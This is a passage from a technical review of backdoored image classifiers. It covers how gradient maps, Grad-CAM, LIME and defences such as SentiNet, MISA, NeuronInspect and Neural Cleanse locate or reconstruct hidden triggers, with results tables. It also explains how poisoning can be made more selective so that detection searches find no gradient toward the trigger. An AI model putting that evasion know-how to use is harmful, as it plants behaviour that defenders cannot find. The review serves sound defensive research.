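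Activation clustering found only 6.6% of poisoned images in the same test, and spectral signatures found only 10.7%. Those figures are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in Chan and Ong's setting, because most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the whole training set, ten times as many images as in that setting. When all the poisoned images had the same target label, they made up about half of the target class, so a rule that marks the smaller group as poisoned could easily mark the clean images instead. A limit on deletions probably held spectral signatures back as well. On VGG-19, it found exactly 30% of the poisoned images in two of the attacks, with no false alarms, as expected if it could delete only 15% of a class that was half poisoned.

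## How accurately do gradient maps mark the trigger on an image that carries it?

A defender with only one suspicious image has to find the trigger from a single gradient map. If the trigger is an opaque patch, the brightest region of the map usually overlaps it but seldom matches its outline. If the trigger covers the whole image, there may be no region worth marking.

### Scoring a map against a known trigger

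Gradient maps are normally hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the network used. With a backdoor, we know which pixels caused the wrong label. Suppose a network recognises a photograph of a harvester but labels it "tench", a kind of fish, after someone adds a yellow square. The square must be the cause, so an accurate map for "tench" should highlight it.

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used this idea to score seven kinds of map on 36 backdoored networks that classify ImageNet photographs. In its harvester example, the map highlighted some hay and missed the square.

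The 36 networks are 12 each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and shallower design. Half have one target class, and their trigger is a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The others have eight target classes, each with its own trigger that differs from the rest in colour, shape or texture. The trigger is always in the bottom right corner in half of the 36 networks, and its position is random in the rest.

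Lin and colleagues use two main scores, intersection over union (IoU) and recovery rate. IoU is the area where the marked region and the true trigger overlap, divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect mark scores 1. To measure the recovery rate, they replace the marked pixels with those of the original clean image and count how often the network then gives the correct class.

A map can do well on one score and badly on the other. Marking the entire image would remove every trigger, but the IoU for a 20-pixel patch in a 224 × 224 image would be below 0.01. A mark can also cover almost all of a patch without disabling it. In one AlexNet example, the few patch pixels left after the replacement still caused a wrong answer.

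Lin and colleagues compute IoU using rectangles, not the highlighted pixels. They run an edge detector over the map and draw the smallest rectangle that contains every detected edge. This can overstate the map's accuracy. If a map highlights only the one-pixel outline of a 40-by-40-pixel patch, it marks 156 of the patch's 1,600 pixels, but the rectangle around the outline gets a perfect IoU.

The rectangle can also give a good map a low score. If a map highlights an entire 40×40-pixel patch in the bottom right corner and a spot at the centre of the image, the rectangle stretches from the centre to the corner, and the IoU is 1,600/112² = 0.13. The edge detector blurs the map first, so isolated specks may disappear, but the bright hull of a ship would remain. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a single rectangle cannot handle two separate triggers.

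### Plain gradients on patches

The table shows the results for plain gradients on the 18 networks with one target class. Each cell gives the average IoU and then the recovery rate.

| Network | Patch position | 20 pixels a side | 40 pixels a side | 60 pixels a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Corner | 0.54, 73% | 0.32, 45% | 0.27, 24% |
| VGG-16 | Random | 0.53, 92% | 0.46, 89% | 0.47, 84% |
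| ResNet-50 | Corner | 0.26, 56% | 0.20, 79% | 0.64, 97% |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.27, 45% | 0.40, 55% | 0.49, 71% |
| AlexNet | Corner | 0.60, 98% | 0.47, 73% | 0.46, 71% |
| AlexNet | Random | 0.57, 88% | 0.67, 94% | 0.74, 98% |

The IoU averages 0.46 over the 18 networks. If the patch is 20 pixels a side, a surrounding square about 30 pixels a side would get that score, as would a square about 14 pixels a side inside the patch. Such a map is accurate enough to show a person where to look, but not to cut out the trigger cleanly.

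On VGG-16 with a corner patch, the IoU fell from 0.54 to 0.32 to 0.27 as the patch grew, as expected if the network's response spreads over more pixels. Lin and colleagues found that the marked region in VGG-16 was confined to the edges of large patches. The recovery rate also fell, from 73% to 24%, so the rectangles must often have left part of the patch uncovered.

ResNet-50 does not follow that order, and in three of the six rows the largest patch has the highest IoU. This may be partly because the same error in pixels lowers IoU less for a larger patch. A rectangle that extends 5 pixels too far on every side gets an IoU of 0.44 for a 20-pixel patch but 0.73 for a 60-pixel one. Each cell represents one trained network, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

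### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation produces a sharper map than the plain gradient by setting negative signals to zero during the backward pass, so only positive contributions reach the pixels. This map is no longer the gradient of any output, so the argument for expecting a large gradient at the trigger doesn't directly apply to it.

Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Each channel of that layer has a feature map, a small grid that records how strongly the channel's filter responds at each position. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of channel *k* at position (i, j), *s* for the score of the class to be explained, and Z for the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, which is its average gradient:

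αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose one channel responds only to the trigger, with a value of 3 in the bottom right, and has a weight of 0.5 for the target class. Another responds only to a ship's hull, with a value of 4 in the top left, and has a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 1.5 in the bottom right and −0.8 in the top left. Grad-CAM sets the negative value to zero, which leaves only the trigger's position, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

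The backward pass crosses only the last few layers, where fewer units can switch on or off, and averaging over positions smooths the gradient further. However, the resulting map has low resolution. In a ResNet-50 with 224-pixel images, the last feature maps have 7 × 7 positions, so each position corresponds to a 32 × 32-pixel square of the image, which is larger than the smallest trigger patch.

This coarseness shows in the scores for ResNet-50 with a corner patch, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.16, 0.59 and 0.74 for the three patch sizes. A fixed 50×50-pixel square that contained the patch or lay inside it would score 0.16, 0.64 and 0.69. So the IoU may depend mostly on how close the patch is in size to the blob on the map. The recovery rate was 100% for the two smaller patches because the blob covered them completely. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM often marked only a small area inside the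 trigger, and removing that area did not disable the backdoor.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, so only regions that are bright on both remain. The other three methods do not use gradients. Occlusion slides a blank window over the image and records how the output changes. Feature ablation does something similar with fixed groups of pixels. LIME covers different parts of the image and fits a linear model to the outputs. These averages for the 18 networks with one target class come from the results that Lin and colleagues tabulate:

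| Method | Average IoU | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |

LIME has the best recovery rate, and Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger, but its average IoU is slightly lower than that of a plain gradient. LIME is also much slower, because it needs many runs of the network for each map. Feature ablation, the slowest method, took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

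LIME also had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with eight target classes, but some of those rates seem to depend on very few images. For ResNet-50 with triggers of different shapes at random positions, the seven methods' recovery rates are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests a sample of only seven images. For VGG-16 with the same kind of triggers, the rates are all multiples of one quarter.

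### Scoring individual pixels

BackX, a later benchmark, avoids rectangles. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, rank all the pixels of a triggered image by their importance on the map. They replace the top *k*% with the same pixels from the clean original and run the backdoored network again. Three measurements follow:

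- the attack success rate after the replacement, which should be low;
- the trigger recall, which is the share of the trigger's pixels that are in the top *k*%;
- the change in the scores of the target class and the true class, compared with their values on the clean and triggered images.

If *k* matches the trigger's share of the image, the recall is also the share of marked pixels that belong to the trigger. A recall of *r* then gives a pixel-by-pixel IoU of r/(2 − r), so a recall of 0.70 would give an IoU of 0.54.

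Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs, mainly with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks. One of their two attacks blends a fixed watermark into a known region of the image, usually at 50% visibility. The other, SSBA, adds faint patterns that differ from image to image. In both attacks, the networks gave nearly every triggered image the attacker's label.

The comparison covered nine methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM. For the watermark, pixel-level methods generally did better than Grad-CAM. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while methods that average along a path, such as integrated gradients, did best on traffic signs and had results that varied less between datasets.

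SmoothGrad and AGI were among the best methods at finding the important pixels. AGI is a variant of integrated gradients that starts from images altered to change the prediction. Yang and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table, so the ranking is easier to judge than the size of the gaps. Results for plain gradients and Grad-CAM varied more between network designs than those for most other methods, which fits the large differences Lin and colleagues found between VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet.

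Gradient methods marked the trigger better with absolute values than with signed ones on all three datasets. This makes sense, because a trigger pixel matters whether the target score rises or falls when the pixel gets brighter. Grad-CAM's results hardly changed. Integrated gradients benefited less from absolute values when the images were darker, which Yang and colleagues attribute to those images being closer to the black baseline.

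Accuracy also depends on which output the map explains. Gradient and path methods found more of the trigger when they explained the target class's score than when they explained its probability, while Grad-CAM did better with the probability. The difference shrank as the number of classes grew. The paper's main text reports that the path methods explained scores in the final comparison, but its appendix reports that they explained probabilities.

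For plain gradients, the result agrees with Chan and Ong's finding that the target class is a poor label for the loss. With the target label *y*, the loss is E = −log p_y, so

∇p_y = −p_y ∇E

The gradient of the target probability therefore points along the same line as the loss gradient with the target label, and it includes the same contrasts with unrelated classes. Yang and colleagues also tried explaining a contrast between classes, which is more similar to using the base label. For path methods, this worked about as well as their usual choice of output, but for gradient methods it did not.

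Yang and colleagues found that making the watermark more visible did not make it easier to locate, and sometimes made it harder. They suggest this is because a network can learn an obvious trigger without adjusting its weights finely. The result also fits the argument that a fainter trigger needs a steeper slope. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 99.3% of triggered images even at 10% visibility. Varying the share of poisoned training data from 0.1% to 10% had little effect on the maps.

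They recommend averaging gradients over altered copies of the image, despite the extra computation, and using Grad-CAM only together with a finer map. They also conclude that invisible or image-specific triggers are not necessarily harder to defend against.

The evidence for SSBA is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Yang and colleagues report attack success and changes in class scores for SSBA, but not trigger recall. They left ImageNet out of the SSBA tests because replacing random pixels was enough to disable the trigger in large images. If a trigger stops working when almost any part of it is missing, a low attack success rate after replacing the marked pixels does not prove that the map found the trigger.

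### Defences that use the marked region

Some defences need only a rough mark, because they test or replace the marked region afterwards. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, paste the region onto other images:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep everything above 15% of its maximum.
2. Find other classes that parts of the image suggest, compute their maps, and subtract the regions they share with the first map. In a triggered photograph of a face, this should remove the face and keep the trigger.
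3. Paste what remains onto a set of clean images and count how many get the suspicious image's label.
4. Paste a meaningless pattern, such as noise, over the same area and record how confident the network is.

The last step uses noise as a control, because a large region might change the prediction only by hiding the object underneath, and noise of the same size would hide it too. A trigger should change many labels to the target class, while noise in the same place should have little effect. SentiNet measures the effects of the region and the noise, compares them with those for clean images, and flags outliers.

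Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet caught 96.2% of attacks on average and passed 95.4% of clean inputs. Those averages cover adversarial patches, which fool networks that have no backdoor, as well as backdoor triggers. SentiNet assumes that the trigger is a small connected region that works on many images.

A self-driving car may have to act on a suspicious sign rather than reject the image. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore cleans every input without first deciding whether it contains a trigger. It uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential region and replaces that region with a neutral colour. A second network, trained to fill gaps of any shape in clean, unlabelled images, then paints in what was probably there. Removing the region without repainting it could reduce accuracy by up to 10%.

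Doan and colleagues' Februus reduced attack success from 100% to nearly 0% for triggers that work on any image, including ones that covered up to a quarter of the picture. This is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' VGG-16 results, where removing the region marked by Grad-CAM restored the correct class for only 24% of images with a 60-pixel corner patch. That patch would cover about 7% of a 224-pixel image. The two teams used different networks and measured different things, since an image can stop getting the attacker's label without getting the correct one. Doan and colleagues also adjust how much to remove for each task. Lin and colleagues warn that leftover trigger pixels make this kind of cleaning difficult.

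Averaging maps over several images can reduce the effect of ordinary features. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the defender's test set contains some triggered images with their correct labels. It first learns rules that separate misclassified from correctly classified images by the values of late hidden units. For the misclassified images that satisfy a rule, it averages the maps from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, and scales the average so that its values sum to 1. It does the same for all correctly classified images and subtracts the second average from the first. It treats the pixels with the largest differences as the suspected trigger and, at run time, blanks them in any image that satisfies the rule.

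When the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner and the defender had a quarter of the available poisoned images, this method corrected the labels of 93.5% of triggered traffic signs, 85.8% of triggered digits and 62.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. With 1% of the poisoned images, the rates fell to 70.6%, 31.0% and 47.8%. The method blanks the same pixels in every image that satisfies a given rule, so it could miss a trigger whose position varies between images.

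*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) first checks whether an image's map looks unusual, using an anomaly detector trained only on maps of clean images. It computes the maps with DeepSHAP, a method related to integrated gradients. If the detector flags an image, MISA extracts the pixels whose importance is more than two standard deviations above the average and pastes them onto 100 clean images. It reports a trigger if at least half of those images change to the suspicious image's label. If it finds nothing in the pixels, it repeats the procedure on the hidden values of later layers.

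The pasting step prevents the most false alarms. Across all the backdoored networks for handwritten digits, the anomaly detector alone flagged 71.5% of clean images, while the full procedure flagged 0.5%. On CIFAR-10 the full procedure still flagged 15%. MISA also takes about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

Kiourti and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM is too coarse for locating triggers. In one traffic-sign network with a square trigger, detection fell from 100% to 70.7% when they used Grad-CAM to extract triggers. Lin and colleagues note that people can also train networks to produce misleading maps. A harmless-looking map from an untrusted network is therefore weak evidence that an image is clean.

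### Triggers that leave no compact region

MISA's experiments give the broadest comparison of trigger types, with more than 400 backdoored networks trained on images of digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 objects and traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that MISA detected from the pixels and from intermediate layers.

| Trigger | Pixels | Intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 × 3 pixels | 93.6 | 99.4 |
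| Patch, 5 × 5 pixels | 85.1 | 96.9 |
| Patch, 8 × 8 pixels | 74.3 | 94.0 |
| Patch at the top | 89.3 | 98.7 |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1 | 89.1 |
| Patch at the bottom | 93.0 | 99.3 |
| Spread-out pixels | 67.8 | 97.6 |
| Noise over the whole image | 85.4 | 89.3 |
| Smooth overlay | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Instagram filter | 0.3 | 94.0 |

Kiourti and colleagues conclude that maps of the pixels approximate large, central and spread-out triggers poorly. A central patch is harder because the map of a clean image is often bright there too. However, they base this conclusion on detection rates rather than measured overlap with the trigger. Even when the map highlights the right place, an image can count as missed because the anomaly detector passes it or because the extracted pixels don't work on other images.

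The rule for extracting pixels also puts overlays at a disadvantage. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 20% of any set of numbers can be more than two standard deviations above the average, so MISA leaves out at least 80% of a trigger that covers every pixel. The pixels it does extract are mixtures of the overlay and the suspicious image, so pasting them also transfers parts of that image.

A trigger that covers the whole image is not always hard to detect. Noise triggers and the smooth overlay both do, but MISA found the noise triggers from the pixels in 85.4% of cases and never found the overlay. Perhaps a few strong noise pixels can activate the backdoor, while a few pixels from a gradual change in brightness cannot. This also clarifies the BackX result about faint watermarks, which covered a definite region. Faintness alone need not stop a map from finding a trigger, but a faint pattern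 that is also smooth and spread out may be impossible to extract.

Using intermediate layers makes it possible to detect most of these triggers, but it raises the share of clean images wrongly flagged from 2.8% to 14.7% and gives the defender a set of hidden features instead of a region of the image. An Instagram filter changes the colours across the whole image, so there is no smaller region to locate.

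AntidoteRT had the same difficulty with a trigger that gives photographs the style of a sunset. A separate network applies the style and changes the pixels differently in each image. The rules about hidden units detected 88.3% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, but blanking the marked pixels restored the correct class in only 4.6%. No small group of pixels was responsible for the classifier's response to the trigger.

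WaNet's warps should be at least as difficult, since they add no pattern to the image. None of the evaluations described here includes a warp, so this is a prediction from how the trigger works. Filters and style changes are the closest cases that have been measured.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) gives some further evidence on input-specific triggers, using a method without gradients. The method divides an image into regions, repaints one region at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. It ignores regions above a certain size, since these are probably the main object or the background, and then repaints all the regions that changed the prediction. It needs only the network's predictions, but takes almost six seconds per region with its most accurate repainting model.

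On CIFAR-10, the method reduced attack success from 97.2% to 3.3% for small patches and from 100% to 6.1% for blended triggers. For a trigger that adapts to each input, attack success fell from 98.1% to 16.3%, the worst result in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests. They explain that such patterns are harder to isolate region by region and rarely match triggers that the method has already stored. Repainting part of a blended overlay may weaken it enough to change the prediction, so the 6.1% does not show that the method located the whole overlay.

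## Can gradients at clean images reveal a trigger nobody has seen?

A defender who has only a trained network and some clean images can still compute an input gradient for any image and class. Whether those gradients contain a trace of the trigger depends on how the trigger neurons behave when the trigger is absent.

### Trigger neurons that stay off

If the trigger neurons are off for a clean image, the paths through them contribute nothing to its gradient, whichever label the defender uses in the loss. Averaging gradients over more clean images doesn't help if the neurons are off for those images too.

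The three-neuron classifier comes close to this. Its trigger neuron is on for only 0.13% of clean inputs, so the average gradient at x₁ over the clean data is about 0.3 × 0.0013 = 0.0004, compared with 0.01 at each ordinary feature. x₁ therefore has the smallest average gradient on clean inputs, even though its gradient is by far the largest on triggered inputs.

A gradient method can therefore work only if clean images partly activate the trigger neurons or the defender changes the input until those neurons activate.

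There is some evidence that clean images partly activate the neurons that respond to a trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues picked out the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activations differed most between clean and triggered images, then averaged those activations over 1,000 images of each kind. In six backdoored networks, the clean average was between 9% and 25% of the triggered average. For handwritten digits, it was 1.19 on clean images and 4.74 on triggered ones.

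Clean images of the target class probably do not explain the whole figure, though they might activate these neurons for legitimate reasons. About a tenth of the digits belong to that class. If only those digits activated the neurons, and did so as strongly as the trigger does, the clean average would be about 0.47.

However, an active neuron near the output does not guarantee a gradient at the trigger's pixels, because a unit that is off in an earlier layer also blocks the gradient along every path through it. It is also discouraging that Chan and Ong found nothing resembling the trigger when they decomposed the gradients of only the clean target-class images.

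### Comparing the maps of different classes

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, rely on partial activation. They expect the target class's map to have a compact bright spot at the trigger's usual position, even on clean images. Their method has four steps:

1. Remove the final softmax and compute the gradient of every class score at each of several clean images.
2. Set negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, as in guided backpropagation.
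3. Measure the sparseness, smoothness and persistence of each class's maps.
4. Add the three measurements with fixed weights and look for a class whose total is unusually low.

Sparseness is the sum of the map's absolute values. For smoothness, Huang and colleagues apply a Laplacian filter, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, and sum the absolute results. For persistence, they convert the maps of different images to black and white and combine them with exclusive-or, which for two maps leaves only the pixels where they disagree. They then count the remaining pixels. Low values of all three measures should indicate a trigger.

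The outlier test uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the class totals from their median. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its total from the median, divided by this deviation. If five classes have totals of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 4, the median is 11 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the last class has an index of 7. Huang and colleagues report a backdoor when a class with a low total has an index above 2.

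On MNIST, a clean network had an index of 1.77. Networks with square triggers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels a side had indices of 3.64, 6.67, 6.22 and 6.05, and the method identified the right target class each time. It also identified the right class in all 20 traffic-sign networks. Their triggers were 6 to 14 pixels a side, and their indices ranged from 3.04 to 4.03. For a faint trigger covering the whole image, the index was only 2.24.

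The method is fast because it needs no search. It took 3.82 seconds on MNIST, compared with 44.37 seconds for Neural Cleanse, which uses trigger inversion. For the 43 classes of traffic signs, it took 54 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 557. Neural Cleanse flagged the right class and no other in only 11 of the 20 traffic-sign networks, and it missed all four of the largest triggers.

These results are weaker evidence for a visible trigger than they may seem. When each measurement was tested separately on one traffic-sign network, sparseness gave an index of 1.73 and smoothness 1.36, both below the cut-off. Persistence gave 2.9 but also flagged two classes that were not the target. Only the combination of measurements flagged the target class alone, and its weights differ between the two datasets. A defender with an unfamiliar network would have no backdoored examples to help choose the weights.

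The measurements can also be low for reasons unrelated to a trigger. Halving every value in a map halves both its sparseness and smoothness measurements, so a class whose score changes little when clean images are altered can look like a target class. The persistence formula can miscount disagreements when there are more than two maps, because exclusive-or keeps a pixel if an odd number of maps mark it. Given three identical maps, the formula would count every bright pixel as a disagreement.

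Huang and colleagues' experiments show that clean-image gradients can help identify the target class. They did not measure how well the bright region overlapped the trigger, so their experiments don't show that the map marks the trigger's position.

### Moving the input until the neurons switch on

Training keeps the trigger neurons off for clean photographs, because those have correct labels, but the neurons may turn on for images unlike any photograph. In the three-neuron classifier, if x₁ starts at a random value between −5 and 5, it has a one in five chance of exceeding 3. When it does, the trigger neuron is on and the gradient at x₁ is 0.3.

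Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *TRIGS*, start from random images instead of clean ones. For each class, they take 200 gradient steps to produce an image with a very low score for that class, and another 200 to produce one with a very high score. Two penalties discourage extreme pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A network with ten classes gives 20 images, which they call its signature. They then train a separate classifier on the signatures of hundreds of networks known to be clean or backdoored.

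Making an image that scores low for a class may help reveal a trigger. Adding the trigger raises the target class's score at the expense of the others, so it can be an easy way to lower any other class's score. Traces of the trigger may therefore appear in these low-scoring images for most classes, not just the target class.

The table shows the area under the curve, which is the chance that the detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. The "pixel statistics" row uses summaries of each pixel across the signature, such as the mean and median.

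| Images in the signature | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Low scores only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Pixel statistics of both | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

In the CIFAR-10 networks, the triggers were always in the corners, and Hussein and colleagues show a signature with visible traces there. The detector could have learned to check the corners, although its training and test networks had different trigger patterns. That doesn't explain the results for the ImageNet networks, which are vision transformers with their own triggers at random positions. But Hussein and colleagues scored only the detector's decision about each network, not the position or appearance of the traces.

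The method also needs many example networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, performance dropped only slightly with 250 instead of 1,000, but could suffer with only 100. When the example networks had a different architecture from the suspicious network, the area under the curve fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, try to produce a picture of each class that a person can inspect directly. They call this input-agnostic saliency mapping. They begin with a black picture and repeat these steps 650 times:

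1. Subtract the current picture from 128 sample images.
2. Compute the loss gradient of every altered image, using the class of interest as the label.
3. Average the gradients and combine the average with those of earlier steps.
4. Add the result to the picture or subtract it, whichever moves the samples closer to the class, and limit the picture's total length.

The length limit prevents a few pixels from dominating. Another stage removes parts of the image that do not activate the network's convolutional layers, and then the procedure repeats. Each gradient comes from images that earlier steps have changed, so the samples can move far enough from clean data to activate trigger neurons.

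Akhtar and Jalwana trained three backdoored VGG-16 networks on ImageNet and found visible traces of the trigger in the maps of each target class. In one network, a Nike logo caused the prediction "castle", and the castle maps contained traces of the logo. They judged this by eye, gave no score for the match, and tested only visible triggers. One map took about 19 minutes, so mapping all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take nearly two weeks on the same hardware.

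Akhtar and Jalwana also argue that a map of a single image cannot reveal a backdoor when nobody knows which inputs contain the trigger. *NeuronInspect*'s results suggest that this claim is too strong when it comes to identifying a target class, though not when it comes to locating the trigger.

### Trigger inversion as repeated averaging

Trigger inversion also changes clean images step by step, but it looks for a single pattern that is as small as possible. Neural Cleanse uses the mixture formula from poisoning attacks, x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢpᵢ, and searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

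Σₓ E(t, x′) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

Here t is the suspected class, E is the loss with t as the label, the first sum runs over the clean images, and the second sum is the size of the mask. The weight λ sets how much the search favours a small mask over a reliable one, and Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it so that more than 99% of the images get the label t.

For a greyscale image, the derivatives of this objective are

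with respect to pᵢ: mᵢ Σₓ ∂E/∂x′ᵢ
with respect to mᵢ: Σₓ (pᵢ − xᵢ) ∂E/∂x′ᵢ + λ

The loss gradients for the mask and the pattern both contain sums of input gradients over many images. The search therefore computes gradient maps, combines them, changes the images and repeats. Adding gradients from different images cancels some of the variation in ordinary features. A step increases the mask at pixel *i* only if moving that pixel towards the pattern reduces the total loss faster than λ, the weight of the penalty on mask size.

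The defender runs this search for every class and compares the resulting masks. In a backdoored network, the target class should need a much smaller mask than the others. For example, suppose the defender wants to move more than 99% of the three-neuron classifier's class −1 inputs into class +1, and can set values no higher than 5. The defender would have to set about ten ordinary features to 5, but setting x₁ to 5 is enough by itself. The smallest mask therefore has size 1 and marks the trigger.

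That comparison fails if the trigger is large. If the planted trigger also covered ten values, its mask would be no smaller than one made from ordinary features. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, the difference disappeared when the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. The limit on trigger size was about 18% of the image for digits, but 39% for a face-recognition network with 1,283 people. With more classes, it takes a larger change to send every image to a class that has no backdoor, so the target class stands out more.

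Wang, Yao and colleagues also use the anomaly index with a cut-off of 2. All six of their main backdoored networks had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks were below 2. But the cut-off does not adjust for the number of classes. If the mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of untargeted classes would have masks small enough to be flagged by chance, or 29 out of 1,283. Neural Cleanse flagged 23 untargeted people in the backdoored face-recognition network, but none in the clean version.

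The search can miss even small triggers. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class, a single search found only one of them. They needed three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the network to bring every square's success rate below 5%.

A backdoor that works only on one base class is also hard to find, because the standard search looks for a pattern that works on images from all classes. This matters for the backdoors that Chan and Ong's method detected, because each of their attacks poisoned only one base class. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each pair of classes separately, which worked for a digit network but multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

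### When there is no slope towards the backdoor

None of these methods can find a backdoor that does not affect the network's response to clean inputs or to the inputs tried during a search.

Raising the trigger neuron's threshold from 3 to 4.5 and its outgoing weight from 30 to 120 makes the three-neuron classifier much harder to search. At x₁ = 5 the neuron still adds 0.6 to the output, so the backdoor succeeds as often as before. But only about one clean input in 300,000 activates the neuron, and a random start between −5 and 5 does so one time in 20 instead of one time in five.

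The problem is far worse if several pixels must all match the trigger closely. If a greyscale trigger has 3 × 3 pixels, and the backdoor works only when each pixel is within a range one-tenth as wide as the full brightness scale, a random patch will satisfy all nine conditions about once in a billion attempts. Everywhere else the gradient depends only on ordinary features, so trigger inversion uses those features and returns a large mask, as it would for a class with no backdoor. More steps or more clean images don't help, because the gradients contain no information about which direction leads to the trigger.

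A single trigger neuron is not normally this selective, because it adds up weighted pixel values. A partly correct pattern can already activate it, and improving the pattern strengthens the response. To make the backdoor this selective, an attacker would need more neurons that cancel the response to nearly correct patterns. The attacker could, for example, train the network on images with slightly wrong triggers and correct labels.

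Ordinary poisoning seems to produce broader backdoors. The patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered often had missing pixels or the wrong colours, yet they activated the backdoor more than 97.5% of the time. A more selective backdoor would also be less reliable for an attacker, because photographing a sticker at an angle or compressing an image alters the trigger.

Even with ordinary backdoors, the gradient at a clean image may not point toward the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) changed clean images with gradient steps that made the correct class less likely but did not aim for any other class. In backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's target class was among the least common results. With WaNet's warping trigger, it made up 1.03% of results, compared with the 11% expected if the nine wrong classes were equally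 common. The steps crossed the nearest class boundary, which for most images did not lead to the target class.

### Is the recovered pattern the planted trigger?

Successful trigger inversion returns a pattern that works on the network but may differ from the attacker's. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the two patterns in four networks with *BadNets* patches and in two networks from an earlier attack, Trojan Attack. The sizes below are sums of mask values, so a sum of 16 could be a fully opaque 4 × 4 square.

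| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Same position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 | Yes |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | Yes |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 | Yes |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 | Yes |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311 | No |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 | No |

The recovered patterns are smaller partly because the objective rewards small masks. If a network needs only a third of a patch to recognise it, the search will tend to drop the rest. The network may also have learned a slightly different shape or colour from the one in the poisoned images.

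In Trojan Attack, the attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, then retrains the network to connect those neurons with the target class. Wang, Yao and colleagues think the retraining also changes other neurons, so that many patterns can set off the backdoor. The search returns the smallest of these patterns, wherever it is in the image.

A defender who mistakes the recovered trigger for the planted one may test only the recovered trigger and wrongly conclude that the network is nearly safe. In the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger, Wang, Yao and colleagues deleted the 30% of neurons in one layer that the recovered trigger activated most. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

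Abad, Franch and colleagues deliberately searched for alternative triggers. They averaged a network's hidden features over clean images and over triggered images, and took the difference between the two averages as the backdoor direction. They then used gradient steps to change clean images so that the target class became more likely and the features moved in this direction. No pixel value could change by more than 32/255, about an eighth of its range.

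The altered images did not contain the planted trigger, but the backdoored network usually gave them the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this happened for 92% to 100% of the images, depending on the original attack. It also happened after the network had been treated with defences designed to remove the backdoor. One of these, Neural Attention Distillation, retrains the network to imitate a clean one. It reduced the planted triggers' success rate to between 7% and 10%, but the new changes still succeeded in 63% to 85% of cases.

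These changes show that success with the planted trigger is a poor measure of how easily someone can still force the target label. However, they may not all use the backdoor. Gradient steps can fool many networks that have no backdoor, and steps aimed only at the target class did about as well on CIFAR-10. Abad, Franch and colleagues added the backdoor direction to address this problem. But the average triggered image also differs from the average clean one in how much it resembles the target class to the network, so moving along this direction could strengthen ordinary target-class features as well as the backdoor's own.

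Another limitation is that each image gets its own change, so a defender would not obtain a single pattern to draw or to paste onto other images. Abad, Franch and colleagues leave to future work the search for a single alternative trigger that works on many images.

### Exposing the target class from the wrong place

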